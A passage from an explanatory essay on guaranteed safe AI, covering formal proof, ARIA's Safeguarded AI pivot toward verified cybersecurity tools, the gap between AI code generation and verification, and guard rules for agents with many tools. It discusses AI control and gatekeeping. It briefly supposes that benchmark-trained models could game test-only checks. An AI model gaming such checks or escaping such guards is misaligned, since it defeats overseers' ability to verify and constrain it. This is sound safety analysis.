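Proving and modelling probably advanced at different speeds because they provide different feedback. A kernel rejects a wrong proof within seconds or minutes, and agents that model Python can check their work against the real interpreter almost as easily. But a model of a virus has to be tested in laboratory experiments, and a model of how people respond to persuasion has to be tested on people. AI may well speed up that research, but no program can immediately check whether the resulting models are right.

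Omohundro expected in 2024 that PhD-level theorem proving would "open the floodgates" of safety applications. That has begun to happen for software. Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast gave no date beyond "soon", so nobody can say it has failed. But more than three years later, nobody has yet demonstrated provable control over a very capable AI in an open environment.

### How ARIA changed its programme

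The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, has made one of the largest investments in guaranteed safe AI. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in critical industries, and so build consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers. The plan included funding a team to train specialised AI systems for this work.

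In November 2025, ARIA cancelled that part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would soon gain many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have selected no team. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools that any AI system can use for formal modelling and proof.

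Dalrymple also shifted the focus of the applications away from physical systems. He now wanted to demonstrate the tools on a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. His reasons were that AI was giving more people the means for sophisticated cyberattacks and that information technology projects produce results faster.

By May 2026, Ammann was programme director and thought timely international consensus on gatekeepers was "less likely". The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices.

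ARIA's decisions support the optimists on proof search, since the agency stopped paying for an ability that it expected to arrive without its help. They are weaker evidence about whether world models are feasible, because ARIA changed course when AI advanced faster than expected, not after trying and failing to model the physical world. But that speed is a problem for guaranteed safe AI if the models, specifications and international agreements take longer to develop than the AI systems they are supposed to constrain. Ammann also leaves open whether frontier models will remain steerable through 2030, which the programme needs if AI is to do much of the work.

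### The race between generation and verification

AI makes proofs easier to produce, but it also produces more software that needs proving. Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that the ability to verify it hasn't kept pace. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, a task estimated to take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

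Training may widen the gap. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* warns that models trained to do well on benchmarks that only run tests may get better at writing code without getting equally good at proving it correct.

Attackers also have an advantage. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues that offence is structurally easier than defence, and that many industries are slow to repair their systems. For example, medical device makers must comply with regulations on software updates, and some operators can't readily take a system offline. Verified software can't protect these systems until it is installed. Even so, proofs could eliminate many vulnerabilities. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes about 70 per cent of security vulnerabilities to memory errors, which the no-crash proofs are designed to rule out.

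A model that writes code can also write the proof, and can choose a design that makes the proof easy, so the supply of proofs may grow along with the supply of code. Whether proofs keep up depends largely on whether AI produces more programs or more complicated ones. If proof length grows as it did in the seL4 project, ten times as many programs of the same size need ten times as much proof, but one program with a specification ten times as long needs a proof a hundred times as long.

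Human review is harder to speed up than proof. Suppose a team spends one month on a specification and nine months on the proof. If AI makes the proof instant, the team can finish ten projects in the time one used to take. But if AI also writes code a hundred times faster, most of that code will still lack a specification that a person has examined. Ammann's programme is funding tools that would direct reviewers to the decisions that matter most, and it will have to show that reviewers using them can work faster without missing more problems.

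As agents become more capable, their code grows and developers also give them more tools, which a guard has to cover. An agent with ten tools has 45 pairs of tools that might cause harm in combination, such as reading an email and then making a payment. With 100 tools, there are 4,950 pairs, and nobody is likely to write a separate rule for each. A general rule, such as requiring a person's approval for every payment, covers all the pairs that end in a payment, much as the warehouse invariant covered any number of robots.
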